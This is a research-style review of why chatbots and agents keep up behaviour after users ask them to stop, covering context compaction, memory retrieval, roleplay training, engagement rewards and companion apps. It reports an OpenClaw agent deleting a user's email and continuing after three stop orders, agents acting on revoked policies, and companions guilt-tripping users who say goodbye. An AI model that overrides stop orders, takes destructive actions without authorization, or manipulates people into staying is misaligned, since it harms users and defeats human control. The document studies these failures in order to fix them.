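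Some of the failed conversations would have succeeded on a rerun anyway, so Li and colleagues also reran 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B without editing the history. Replacing the model's earlier replies still gave an average score 0.36 higher than these reruns. Most of the conversations in the sample were failures, which leave the most room for replacing the replies to help.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. About 32% of the replacements helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% did harm. Replies just before the final answer mattered no more than older ones, and the amount of attention the model paid to a reply didn't indicate whether that reply was influential. The attention result is another reason for caution about the diagonal pattern that Wan and colleagues found.

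This suggests that replacing an offending reply may work better than arguing about it, because arguing leaves an example of the behavior in the conversation. Some apps let users remove the example by editing the reply or generating a new one. The young roleplayer on Reddit who rewrote a chatbot's messages by hand was doing this. None of these experiments measured how well it works for flirting.

### Testing momentum against a stop request

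Few of these studies include a request to stop, which is the main objection to using them to explain why such requests fail. Simhi and colleagues never tell the model to stop refusing, and nobody in *CAPE* tells it to stop choosing (c). The studies show a tendency to repeat earlier behavior when nothing opposes it. A plain request might easily overcome that tendency, as it seems to in the many chats where a chatbot does as it is told. The tendency isn't necessary for failure either, since Zhu's small model relapsed without any earlier programs of its own to copy.

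Two studies include an instruction that conflicts with the earlier conversation. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, and the conversation then ended with an instruction to answer factually. The earlier pressure had an effect despite this instruction, with a gap of 0.303 on the paper's measure, compared with −0.007 after an equally long neutral conversation. But the pressure came from the user's messages, so the result doesn't show what effect the model's own replies would have had.

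*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match. Models had to revise a text until it met exact requirements, such as a word count, and after each draft a program reported exactly what was still wrong. Many models responded by resubmitting an earlier draft verbatim. Of the attempts that never reached the right length, 85% contained such a repeat.

In one experiment, researchers continued conversations in which the model had begun to repeat itself, once with the whole history and once with only the task, the current draft and the latest correction. Without the older history, Llama-3.1-8B stopped repeating itself 42 percentage points more often, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more often. A model's earlier drafts and the feedback on them can keep it repeating itself even when it has just received an exact correction.

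Models that broke out of the repetition still seldom got the text right. Removing the history raised the final success rate by only 11 points for Llama, to 22%, and 5 points for GLM, to 8%. In other models and tasks, removing it changed the escape rate by between −61 and +36 points, so some models repeated themselves more without it. The deleted history also included the earlier corrections, which may have been useful.

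The same design could settle the question for companions. Researchers would take a conversation with twenty flirtatious replies and add a stop request, such as "Please stop flirting with me." They would then continue it from several versions of the history:

- the original replies
- the same replies rewritten to say the same things without flirting
- the original replies again, but with a neutral persona in the system prompt
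- the rewritten replies with the neutral persona

Each version would also need a copy without the stop request, to show how much the request changes the model's behavior. The researchers would have to keep the user's messages the same and run every version many times, because replies vary by chance. Rewriting the model's earlier replies is better than replacing them with "Acknowledged", since the user's messages make little sense after a string of placeholders. Varying the number of flirtatious replies from zero to forty would show whether a longer history makes the request less effective.

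If the model keeps flirting after the request with the original replies but stops with the rewritten ones, the cause is momentum from its earlier replies. If it flirts equally often with both, the cause is the system prompt, the model's training or the user's own messages, and the versions with a neutral persona would show how much the system prompt contributes. The test should run for at least ten replies after the request, because momentum might cause the first "sweetheart" and the persona might cause another eight replies later.

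## How length, truncation and memory affect a stop request

A chatbot can honor a stop request for a hundred replies and then resume the behavior. The model may have drifted back to its default, but the software that assembles its input can also be responsible. As the conversation grows, the request becomes a smaller part of the input and may have less effect on the replies. When the conversation outgrows the context window, the software may cut the oldest messages, including the request, or replace them with a summary that leaves it out. A memory feature, which saves facts about the user for later chats, may also bring back a preference the user has since cancelled.

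These causes need different fixes. If the request is still in the input but has less influence on the reply, a better model might follow it. No model can follow a request that the software has removed from the input.

### Longer conversations

Conversation length seems to affect active rules differently from rules the user has cancelled. When Varshney and Yadav tested Llama-3.1-8B in ordinary chat, retention of active rules fell with every turn, from 88.7% in the first reply to 65.3% in the eighth. Relapse into cancelled ones stayed between 9% and 13%, with no trend.

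Length may not be the only reason retention fell. The first message set one or two rules, while later replies could have three to follow. The conversations also ranged from four to eight turns, so the results for the eighth reply come only from the longest ones.

Zhu didn't find that relapse increased with distance from the cancellation either. Qwen3-8B wrote the cancelled function in 23.3% of programs when the program came right at the cancellation. The rate fell by 1.7 percentage points between the shortest and greatest distances tested. The uncertainty runs from a fall of 7.5 points to a rise of 3.6, so a large increase over these distances is unlikely. Relapse rates were higher when unrelated messages separated the original requests from the cancellation, so an older instruction may be harder to cancel.

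In Intent-Eval, further rejected proposals lowered accuracy less than the first one did. To test whether the harm from a single rejection persists, Chen and colleagues followed it with four rounds of neutral questions. Accuracy fell by another 2.7 points, less than it fell when such questions were asked without a rejection. Repeated rejections therefore do somewhat more harm than one, but there is no sign that a single rejection does more harm as the conversation continues.

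These results suggest that conversation length affects the two kinds of stop request differently, although none of these experiments tested this on the behavior users complain about. A ban on flirting is a rule the model has to keep following, so it should weaken as the conversation grows, as Llama's retention did. A model that can't drop a withdrawn instruction should fail as soon as the user withdraws it. One possible reason for the difference is that an instruction and its cancellation both end up further back as the conversation grows, so neither gains an advantage. A ban also ends up further back, but the habit it opposes doesn't, because that habit is in the model's weights.

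This inference rests on conversations of about eight turns, while a companion chat can run to thousands of messages. Llama's retention fell by 4.5 points between the first two replies and by 2.8 between the last two. The decline must level off above zero, because a model often satisfies rules such as a ban on the word "very" by accident. These data don't show where it levels off, but it must slow before about turn 31, when a steady loss of 2.8 points a turn would bring retention to zero.

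In SEQUOR's longer conversations, accuracy recovers after a rule change, which suggests that models follow a rule better when it was stated recently. A user might therefore get some of the same benefit by repeating a ban before the behavior returns, though this is tedious for someone who wanted to stop thinking about it.

### When the request falls outside the window

The simplest way to shorten a conversation is to drop its oldest messages. How soon this happens depends on the size of the context window and the length of the messages. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built long test conversations from real ChatGPT exchanges and fit about 257 user messages, with their replies, into 100,000 tokens. At that rate, a 128,000-token window would fill after about 325 exchanges. It would take longer with shorter messages, which may well be typical of companion chats,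 or with newer models, some of which can read a million tokens. But an operator may use less of the window than the model allows, to save money.

Dropping old messages from the context window removes an instruction the user has since withdrawn. But if the user asked the model to stop doing something they had never requested, dropping that message removes the ban and leaves the model's habit. The persona also remains, because the software normally puts the system prompt back at the top of every input. A model whose system prompt tells it to be "warm and playful" can therefore go back to using pet names once the user's "no more pet names" has left the window.

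The model's own replies may preserve a request after the user's original message has been cut from the context. One method that Wang and colleagues tested kept only the last five turns, and it almost never preserved a rule from the first message of their constructed conversations. In real coding sessions, it preserved 17.5% of the users' rules, partly because the agents had sometimes restated a rule while working. Similarly, a companion's reply of "I'll remember, no pet names" might stay in the context after the user's request is gone, and a run of replies without pet names might also help prevent the behavior from returning. Nobody in these studies tested this in a companion chat.

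### What summaries leave out

Many products use compaction instead of cutting messages. The model summarizes the conversation, and the software gives it the summary in place of the original messages. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, an agent can still store the full history, but it no longer acts on it. A user could therefore scroll up and see the stop request even though the model's input no longer contains it.

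In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined what such summaries omit. They took 44 real coding sessions with at least one compaction and used a language model to find 269 requirements that users had stated before compaction. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. The sample is small, and another language model judged which requirements the summaries kept, but the gap is wide.

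Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. The same reasoning would apply when a user says "stop flirting" during a romance. To continue the story, the model needs to know who the characters are and what happened last night, but not that the user asked for the flirting to end. A summary that describes the characters as flirtatious would make the problem worse.

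They also tracked three rules against cheating in a programming test. On average, summaries had lost 0.92 of the rules at the first compaction, 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth, even though the prompt for the summary asked for constraints that should persist. The model writes each new summary from the last one, so a lost rule has no way back unless somebody states it again. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models, however, since some compacted far more often than others and would dominate the later averages. The models also differed greatly in how many of the three rules an average summary omitted:

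| Model | Rules missing from an average summary, out of three |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |

Compacting earlier or later made little difference to how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 performed the tasks themselves. An operator who checks only whether a conversation continues smoothly after compaction could easily miss that the user's stop request has been lost.

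Wang and colleagues report much heavier losses. They inserted rules into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the methods they tested preserved only 17% of the rules on average. Their test was harsher than most real chats. The user stated the rule once, usually in the first message, most of the summarizing models were fairly small, and each of the ordinary chat histories combined about 128 separate conversations. Even for rules that users had stated naturally in real software projects, the best method preserved only 28.6%.

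To check that the missing rules mattered, the researchers asked a model to choose between two answers, one of which broke the rule. After compaction, the model chose the permitted answer about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. When they added the rule after the summary, this rose to between 94% and 98%, so the model could follow the rules when it had them.

Several things improved a rule's chances of surviving:

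- **A shorter conversation.** At 10,000 tokens, summaries of one kind of agent conversation preserved about 90% of the rules.
- **A later position.** Models writing summaries mostly preserved rules better when they came near the end. Earlier research on finding facts in long texts had found that the middle was the worst place, but here the beginning was usually worse.
- **Plainer wording.** Adding "For the rest of this session" and "This is an important constraint" raised the share that one model preserved from 9.1% to 24.1%. Either phrase alone achieved most of that.
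- **Repetition.** Stating a rule in several messages helped, but the benefit leveled off after about 30 of them.

A user can help a stop request last by writing "For the rest of this chat, don't flirt with me" instead of "stop it", and by repeating the request now and then. But the gains from wording were modest, and the user usually can't see when the next compaction is coming. A saved setting that the software adds to every input should be more reliable than any message in the chat, because it doesn't depend on the summary.

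### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of a request lost in compaction occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that can run commands on a computer, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting messages. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

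In posts that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, Yue says the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, describes this as what Yue believes happened. The posts Willison reproduces don't include the summary the agent worked from, so readers can't confirm her account.

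A lost instruction would explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after Yue told the agent to stop. According to Willison's description of her screenshot, she ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 PM, the last time with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail, and Yue had to run to her computer to end it.

The earlier compaction can't have removed those messages, because they came after it. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its current run of commands, so that the model didn't read them in time. Or the model may have read them and carried on. The screenshot doesn't show which happened. Training a model to obey "stop" doesn't help if the message arrives after the work is done, so an agent needs a stop control that halts the software directly.

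Wang and colleagues reproduced the first half of the incident. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a simulated inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions. They ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random starts with five versions of that message.

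The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward it deleted email in 30 of the 100 sessions. These included 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (about 37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The message to continue came only after compaction, so it may account for some of the increase from zero to 30. The difference between 37% and 8% is better evidence that losing the rule caused deletions.

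When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. A summary can change the task as well as omit a rule. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional and spam email. A user who repeats a ban after compaction may have the same problem if the summary already includes the unwanted behavior as part of the story.

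### Memory that brings back a cancelled preference

A memory store keeps information across chats. The software saves short records, such as "the user prefers informal replies", and later searches for any related to the newest message and adds them to the model's input. If a user changes a preference, many systems keep the old record as history and mark it as no longer valid. This only works if the software checks the mark before adding the record to the model's input.

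Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems that developers can build into their products. They stored an old policy and its replacement in each system, asked an ordinary question, and gave the retrieved records to an agent, which had to choose an action. Nine models served as the agent. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed a company to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one prohibited it.

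The researchers stored the change in two ways. Where the system supported this, they entered the old record as already revoked. They also described the change in plain text, so the system had to detect it.

| System | Old record entered as revoked | Change described in plain text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphiti | Returns the old record, ranked first | Records the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
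| mem0 | Withholds it by default, but returns it ranked first if a setting is changed | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Keeps no old record | 0 of 9 |
| cognee | Keeps no old record | 0 of 9 |
| Zep | Can't accept a record in this form | 6 of 9, but doesn't tell the application |

Graphiti and the altered version of mem0 returned the revoked record in all 81 combinations of scenario and model. This is evidence from only nine searches, because the model making the decision doesn't affect what the store returns. The search ranked records by similarity to the question, regardless of whether they were still valid, and the old record ranked above its replacement every time. Shen and colleagues suggest that old policies often used more absolute wording, which the search favored.

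With these two configurations, agents took the prohibited action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. They received only the text of the records, without dates or validity marks, so they could not reliably tell which policy was current. Instructing them to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. When the software withheld revoked records before the agent saw them, the rate fell to zero.

A user who tells a chatbot to stop doing something describes the change in plain text, so the last column of the table is closer to a stop request. That column shows that three of the systems never recorded the revocation. Yet agents took the prohibited action in only about 5% of trials with cognee and 10% with Graphiti, compared with 45% with Zep. Evidently, a model doesn't always act on an old preference when the memory system fails to record its cancellation. The text of the saved records may often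 have made the change clear even when the system hadn't marked it.

None of these tests involved a companion app. If a companion's memory held "enjoys flirtatious banter" from March and "wants to keep things friendly" from May, a similar system could return both, or only the older one. A user who opened a new chat in June would then see the old behavior again, with no earlier replies in the chat to explain it. Even if the user had never asked for the flirting, the software might have saved it as a preference because it took up so much of the conversation.

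Memory that retrieves records by similarity is also poorly suited to storing bans. A ban applies to every reply, but the search returns only the records that best match the newest message. "How was your day?" has little in common with a note banning flirting, so the software may omit the note, and the model may reply, "Better now that you're here, gorgeous." An operator could avoid this by adding bans to every input instead of relying on the search.

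## What companion models are trained and instructed to do

A stop request can reach the model intact and still fail because the model's training or system prompt favors the behavior. Companies that make companion models want them to stay in character and keep users coming back. Training a model toward either goal could make it worse at stopping, even if nobody at the company decided that it should ignore stop requests.

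### Learning to play a character

Developers often improve a model's role-play by fine-tuning it on sample answers in a character's voice. This makes similar answers more likely, but it doesn't separate how the character talks from how the character treats people, so a model that learns to imitate a pushy character well will also be pushy. For a model to learn from such samples to stop when asked, the samples would need to include characters who do so.

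Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, found that training a model to play characters also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. They used the roleplay collection RoleBench to train 95 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each for a different character. The original model refused 98.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the 95 versions refused an average of 74.8%, with larger drops for more villainous characters.

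The study shows that teaching a model a character can unintentionally weaken behavior from its earlier training. Respect for a user's objection could weaken in the same way, but the study isn't direct evidence about stop requests. A model that had simply become more obliging would refuse fewer harmful requests and also stop more readily when asked, since both involve giving way to the user.

The loss is also largely avoidable. Zhao and colleagues identified the training examples that seemed most likely to make the model unsafe, and penalized it for departing from the original model's answers on them. In a test with ten characters, the refusal rate was 76.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 92.5% with their method, with about the same roleplay score.

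Some companion models were trained on fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the research group of the roleplay app Chai, describes a system used on the app. The system used a model fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. Characters in novels often tell each other to stop, but whether anyone does depends on the plot. A model trained on novels may therefore respond to a user's "stop" with more dramatic dialogue instead of stopping.

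That link is plausible but untested. Neither paper reports how often its training text contains a stop request or what follows one. Irvine and colleagues released 50 million partial conversations from Chai, so somebody could search them for stop requests and see how the chatbot replied. Each conversation appears once for every reply in it, so anyone counting the requests would first have to remove the duplicates.

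### Rewards for staying in character

Developers can also reward a model for consistency. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to models that play patients, students and chat partners. These models often drop their roles. A simulated patient with depression might cheer up after a few messages, which makes it useless for training a counseling program.

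Another model, acting as judge, scored the dialogue in several ways. One score, line-to-line consistency, compares each line with the same speaker's earlier lines. For a speaker with *T* lines, it is

C = (1 / (*T* − 1)) × Σ minᵢ J(*i*, *t*), for *t* = 2 to *T* and every earlier line *i*

J is 1 if two lines are consistent and 0 if they clearly conflict. Because the formula takes the minimum, a new line gets a 0 if it conflicts with any earlier line. The score is the share of lines after the first that don't contradict anything the speaker has already said.

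Suppose Theo, the invented interview coach, says "I'll always call you gorgeous" in his first line and asks a practice question in his second. The user then asks him to stop using pet names, and he speaks three more times. If the judge follows its instructions literally, the scores would probably be:

| What Theo does after the request | Lines without a conflict | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses and keeps using pet names | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
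| Drops the pet names without comment | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Says "No more pet names" and keeps his word | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Says "No more pet names", then relapses in his last line | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

Theo's score doesn't necessarily fall when he drops a behavior, but it may fall when he agrees to drop it. It also falls if he promises to stop and then relapses, which is what a user would want. The scoring's worst feature is that a flat refusal gets full marks. The judge can see the user's request in the conversation and might excuse the change, but its instructions include no exception for changes the user requested.

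Abdulhai and colleagues used a different score for training, which checks each line against the character's background. The judge is given only the background and that line, so its score can't take into account what the user asked for. If the background says that Theo flirts with everyone, a flirtatious line passes even when the user has just begged him to stop, and a line in which he agrees, such as "No more pet names," could fail. The model being trained has the request in its context, but this score can't reward it for honoring the request.

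The training raised this score by 58.5% in open-ended chat, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may "penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective". They weren't building companions and didn't test stop requests, so their work shows only how a reward that seems sensible could train a character to keep up a behavior the user objects to. A developer could reduce the risk by showing the judge the whole conversation and instructing it that the user's objections override the character's background.

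### Rewards for keeping people talking

For Chai's 2023 system, Irvine and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how engaging a reply would be. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. This changed which replies users saw without changing the chatbot's weights.

Asking people to rate millions of replies would have been expensive, so the researchers used signals that users already gave. In the simplest version, they counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message after it. In another, they counted a reply as bad if the user regenerated it. In a third, they used star ratings.

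Under the simplest rule, a character's line counts as engaging if the user replies, even if the reply is a protest. Suppose a character writes, "Come sit closer, gorgeous," and the user answers, "Please stop calling me that." The character's line counts as engaging, but it would have counted as a failure if the user had closed the app in disgust. A later version required two more messages from the user, but "Please stop" followed by "I said stop" would meet that requirement too. The user had to press the regenerate button to register an objection.

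The system did not necessarily learn to provoke protests. A reward model learns from averages, so if unwanted advances usually drove people away within a message or two, it would learn to score them low. Its input also included the recent conversation, so it could have learned that flirting right after "stop" ends chats. But it worked best with only the last 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Once the request was further back than that, the reward model would score a new advance as if nobody had objected.

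Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with no reward model over thirty days, using separate groups of new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that users were unlikely to reject retained about twice as many additional users as choosing replies likely to keep them typing, although it barely lengthened conversations. This is evidence against the idea that ignoring objections is good for business. A company that wants users to return next month has a reason to notice what they dislike, which conversation length measures poorly.

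Rewarding longer conversations could still favor romance. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and people who enjoy romance probably stay longer anyway, but a reward model can learn from it all the same. It could score flirtatious replies higher because some users enjoy them, and then select those replies for a user who doesn't.

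### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Saying goodbye is like asking to stop the whole conversation, and it is easier to test than other stop requests because its meaning is usually clear. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people judged whether each of the 200 replies collected per app was emotionally manipulative.

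| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellness app. A model wrote the users' side of these chats, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". The apps' replies are real, so the study is good evidence of what the apps can produce, but weaker evidence of how often real users see such replies.

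The category of manipulative replies is broad. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without meaning harm. Others claimed that the companion needed the user, or described the character grabbing the user's arm. Only about 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye. Most of the companions evidently recognized it but argued against it, just as Maoxiang's companion argued when its user objected to sexual talk.

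The replies came after only four exchanges, so a long conversation can't explain them, but the characters might. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users create many of the characters on such apps. A clingy reply may therefore come from a description another user wrote rather than from the company's instructions.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral answer, 1.59 after the character grabbed them by the arm, and 3.60 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

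Many of these extra messages weren't signs of interest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had written back after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Anger helped explain why participants sent more messages, but enjoyment didn't. Under Chai's simplest rule, all of these manipulative replies would have counted as engaging.

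The tactics can also drive users away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 when the companion answered neutrally, 74 when it grabbed the user's arm, and 70 when it pleaded that it needed the user. The average was only 43 for "one more thing", which had also kept people talking longest. A company that tracked both conversation length and users' likelihood of leaving would have reason to drop the possessive replies and keep the teasing ones.

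### When the system prompt asks for flirting

An operator can also cause the behavior directly by describing the character as flirtatious in the system prompt. When the user objects, the model has conflicting instructions from the operator and the user, and some developers publish rules for resolving the conflict.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's own instructions rank highest, followed by the developer's (here, the operator's) and then the user's. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher-ranking one, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Much of the Spec consists of defaults that users can change. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one despite the default against abuse.

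A user who objects to a habit of ChatGPT itself usually faces only a default, so the request should win. In a companion app built by another company, the result depends on what the operator wrote. Three invented system prompts show the range:

- **"Theo may flirt if the user enjoys it."** The user's objection settles the matter, and there is no conflict.
- **"Theo is flirtatious."** The operator's higher rank favors flirting, but the operator presumably wants the flirting to please the user. Following the spirit of the instruction, Theo can stop.
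- **"Theo keeps flirting even if the user objects."** This is a real conflict, and the operator wins unless one of OpenAI's own rules forbids the behavior.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which plays a similar role for the Claude models, also generally gives operators more trust than users. Operators can assign a persona and limit what users may change, such as the language of the replies, but users have some protections that operators can't override. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider whether an instruction makes sense for a legitimate business, and give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm increases.

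The constitution supports stop requests more explicitly because it treats requests for more caution differently from requests for less. In its example, the system prompt allows cursing, but a message in the user's turn, supposedly from the operator, tells Claude not to curse. Claude can comply without checking who wrote the message because it would honor the same request from a user. By the same reasoning, a user should be able to end flirting that the operator allows but does not require.

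The example doesn't settle what happens when the operator requires the behavior. The constitution gives the example of an airline telling its chatbot not to discuss the weather, an odd but acceptable instruction because the airline may have a good reason for it. It is much harder to think of a legitimate reason for flirting with someone who has refused it. So Claude should probably follow the user's request over the third prompt, whereas OpenAI's ranking by itself favors the operator.

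Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update to the Model Spec clarified its principles on which relational interactions are appropriate for teens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that personalization in the company's own products should never override principles above the "guideline" level, so a ChatGPT persona can't be used to get around the stricter rules.

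These documents describe what the developers intend, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes. They also don't govern companion apps that run on other companies' models, such as Chai's 2023 chatbot, which used the openly available model GPT-J.

Tests suggest that models tend to follow the operator over the user. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) put business policies in the system prompt and had users directly request something the policy prohibited. Six models clearly broke the policy in only 0.2% to 3.9% of replies. This result may not apply to a user who says "stop flirting", because that user is asking for less than the operator allows. A model could enforce the operator's limits strictly and still let users set stricter ones.

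An operator could remove most of the doubt with one sentence, such as "If the user asks you to stop flirting, stop." That may not be enough for every model, since two models in the "lantern" roleplays overrode the player's safety signals in most conversations despite a similar instruction.

### The case for staying in character

Some companions that carry on after "stop" are working as intended. Many users choose a character because it has a will of its own. A user playing a kidnapped heroine who says "stop" would be annoyed if the villain apologized and untied her. A jealous boyfriend is unconvincing if he becomes reasonable after one complaint, and so is a depressed patient who recovers in three messages. Breaking off the scene whenever the word appeared would spoil what these users came for, and some of them pay for it.

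Caution also may not always serve users better. De Freitas and colleagues note that people reacted with something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay. Chen and Hiniker, who are very critical of companion apps, cite earlier research in which companions gave emotional support and reduced loneliness. A company that made its characters blander to prevent unwanted advances could take something valuable from users who had never complained.

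This is a good argument against treating "stop" as a universal command, but a much weaker defense of the failures that users report. The woman whose companion turned every topic toward sex wasn't playing a heroine in distress, and neither were the Replika users who had chosen a brother or a friend. Theo can stop using pet names and still be warm, playful and useful in interview practice. In most stop requests, the user wants the character to behave differently, which a good writer could manage without abandoning the character.

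When it is unclear whether the user means a request to stop, the model can pause the story and ask once whether they want the scene to change. If the user was only writing a line for the heroine, the interruption takes a few seconds. Continuing when the user meant it can do far more harm, especially if the user is a minor or has been assaulted. Users who dislike the interruption could turn it off in advance and agree on a safeword instead.

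### Intent and neglect

A companion model may ignore a user's objection because its company wanted it to, or because the company never thought to prevent it. The replies may look identical in both cases, so users' accounts, such as those Chen and Hiniker collected, aren't enough to show which happened.

The Chai paper comes closer because it describes the company's own methods. Irvine and colleagues call engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimize, so they meant to keep people talking. Their labels make no exception for protests, but nothing in the method suggests they wanted protests ignored. The omission looks more like an oversight in a convenient measure. Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that produced any. Its 2025 system may have differed from the one in the paper, but a published interest in engagement is evidently a poor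 guide to how an app treats someone who wants to leave.

Flourish's result of zero shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. Its business model could explain this, since Flourish is a public benefit corporation and didn't sell premium add-ons at the time of the study. The reason could also be that it offers a single wellness companion instead of a catalog of dramatic characters. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" the moment of farewell, but later leave open whether the behavior comes from optimization, prompting or fine-tuning, and whether the designers know about it.

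A company may not foresee that its characters will keep flirting after a user refuses, but it can learn this from its reviews. Replika's users complained for years before the 2023 restriction, which seems to have worked quickly. This does not prove that Luka wanted the advances to continue, but it makes ignorance a poor explanation for the later complaints.

Outsiders could narrow down the causes with a better test. They could create a character whose description gives equal weight to flirting and to talking about her cat, then ask her in separate chats to stop each one. If she stops talking about the cat but keeps flirting, the model can follow a stop request, and the description doesn't explain the difference. The more likely cause would be the model's training or something the operator added. Repeating the test on free and paid accounts would show whether the flirting persists more where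 it helps sell a subscription.

Even a clear result wouldn't show what anyone at the company intended. To learn that, investigators would need the system prompts, the training labels, and records of what staff did about complaints. According to *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), companion platforms rarely disclose their reward structures or safety policies, and such disclosures often fail to predict how the chatbot behaves. Investigators would therefore also need to test the product.

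## Training models to drop a behavior

Developers can help a model honor stop requests by changing its prompt or its weights. Changing the prompt requires no training and eliminated relapse in Zhu's coding tests, but other software has to detect every stop request and rewrite the prompt. A trained model could honor the request without that software if the request is still in its context.

### Rebuilding the prompt

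Zhu's system, ReBIND, keeps a ledger of the user's requirements. Each entry holds one requirement and a small program that checks whether the output meets it. When the user withdraws a requirement, ReBIND marks its entry as withdrawn instead of deleting it. Before the model answers, ReBIND writes a new prompt containing the task and a numbered list of the requirements still in force. The model receives this prompt instead of the conversation, so the withdrawn requirement no longer appears in its input.

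Zhu compared compilation with two kinds of retry, allowing each method three attempts and 4,000 tokens per task. In blind retries, a checker reported which requirements the model had broken but had no record of what the user had withdrawn, so it never flagged a cancelled function. The relapse rate was 0.250. It fell to 0.025 when the checker had access to the ledger and could flag the cancelled function, and to 0.000 with compilation. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a record of the withdrawal.

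The compiled prompt added 398 tokens per task. By a fuller count, each finished program took 1.49 times as many tokens as it did with the ordinary conversation. Compilation also disrupted the format of the answers. When Zhu varied the number of extra functions, 6.7% to 10.6% of the outputs from compiled prompts couldn't be read as code. The relapse rate excludes these outputs, so a rate of zero doesn't mean every user would get a working program.

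Listing the current rules probably isn't enough unless the old conversation is also removed. When Varshney and Yadav gave Llama-3.1-8B both the rules and the old conversation, it still relapsed at rates of 8% to 16%. Their tasks and models differ from Zhu's, but this suggests that ReBIND's zero relapse rate depends on hiding the cancelled request.

A companion app can't easily do that, because the conversation is the story. Compilation also works better for withdrawn instructions than for objections. It can leave out a withdrawn request for bullet points, but it has to include "no flirting" in the new prompt as a rule, which the model may break. The software must also recognize the objection, whereas in these tests the scripts supplied that information.

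### Teaching a model to track the rules

Varshney and Yadav's method, StateWise, trains the model to keep the ledger itself. The first two of its three stages use ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good examples.

The first stage fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 9,200 examples of three kinds. Some were single requests with a rule that a program could check. Others contained a conversation and a correct list of its current and withdrawn rules. The rest included the correct list and a reply that obeyed it. Llama wrote these replies before the fine-tuning, and a program discarded the bad ones.

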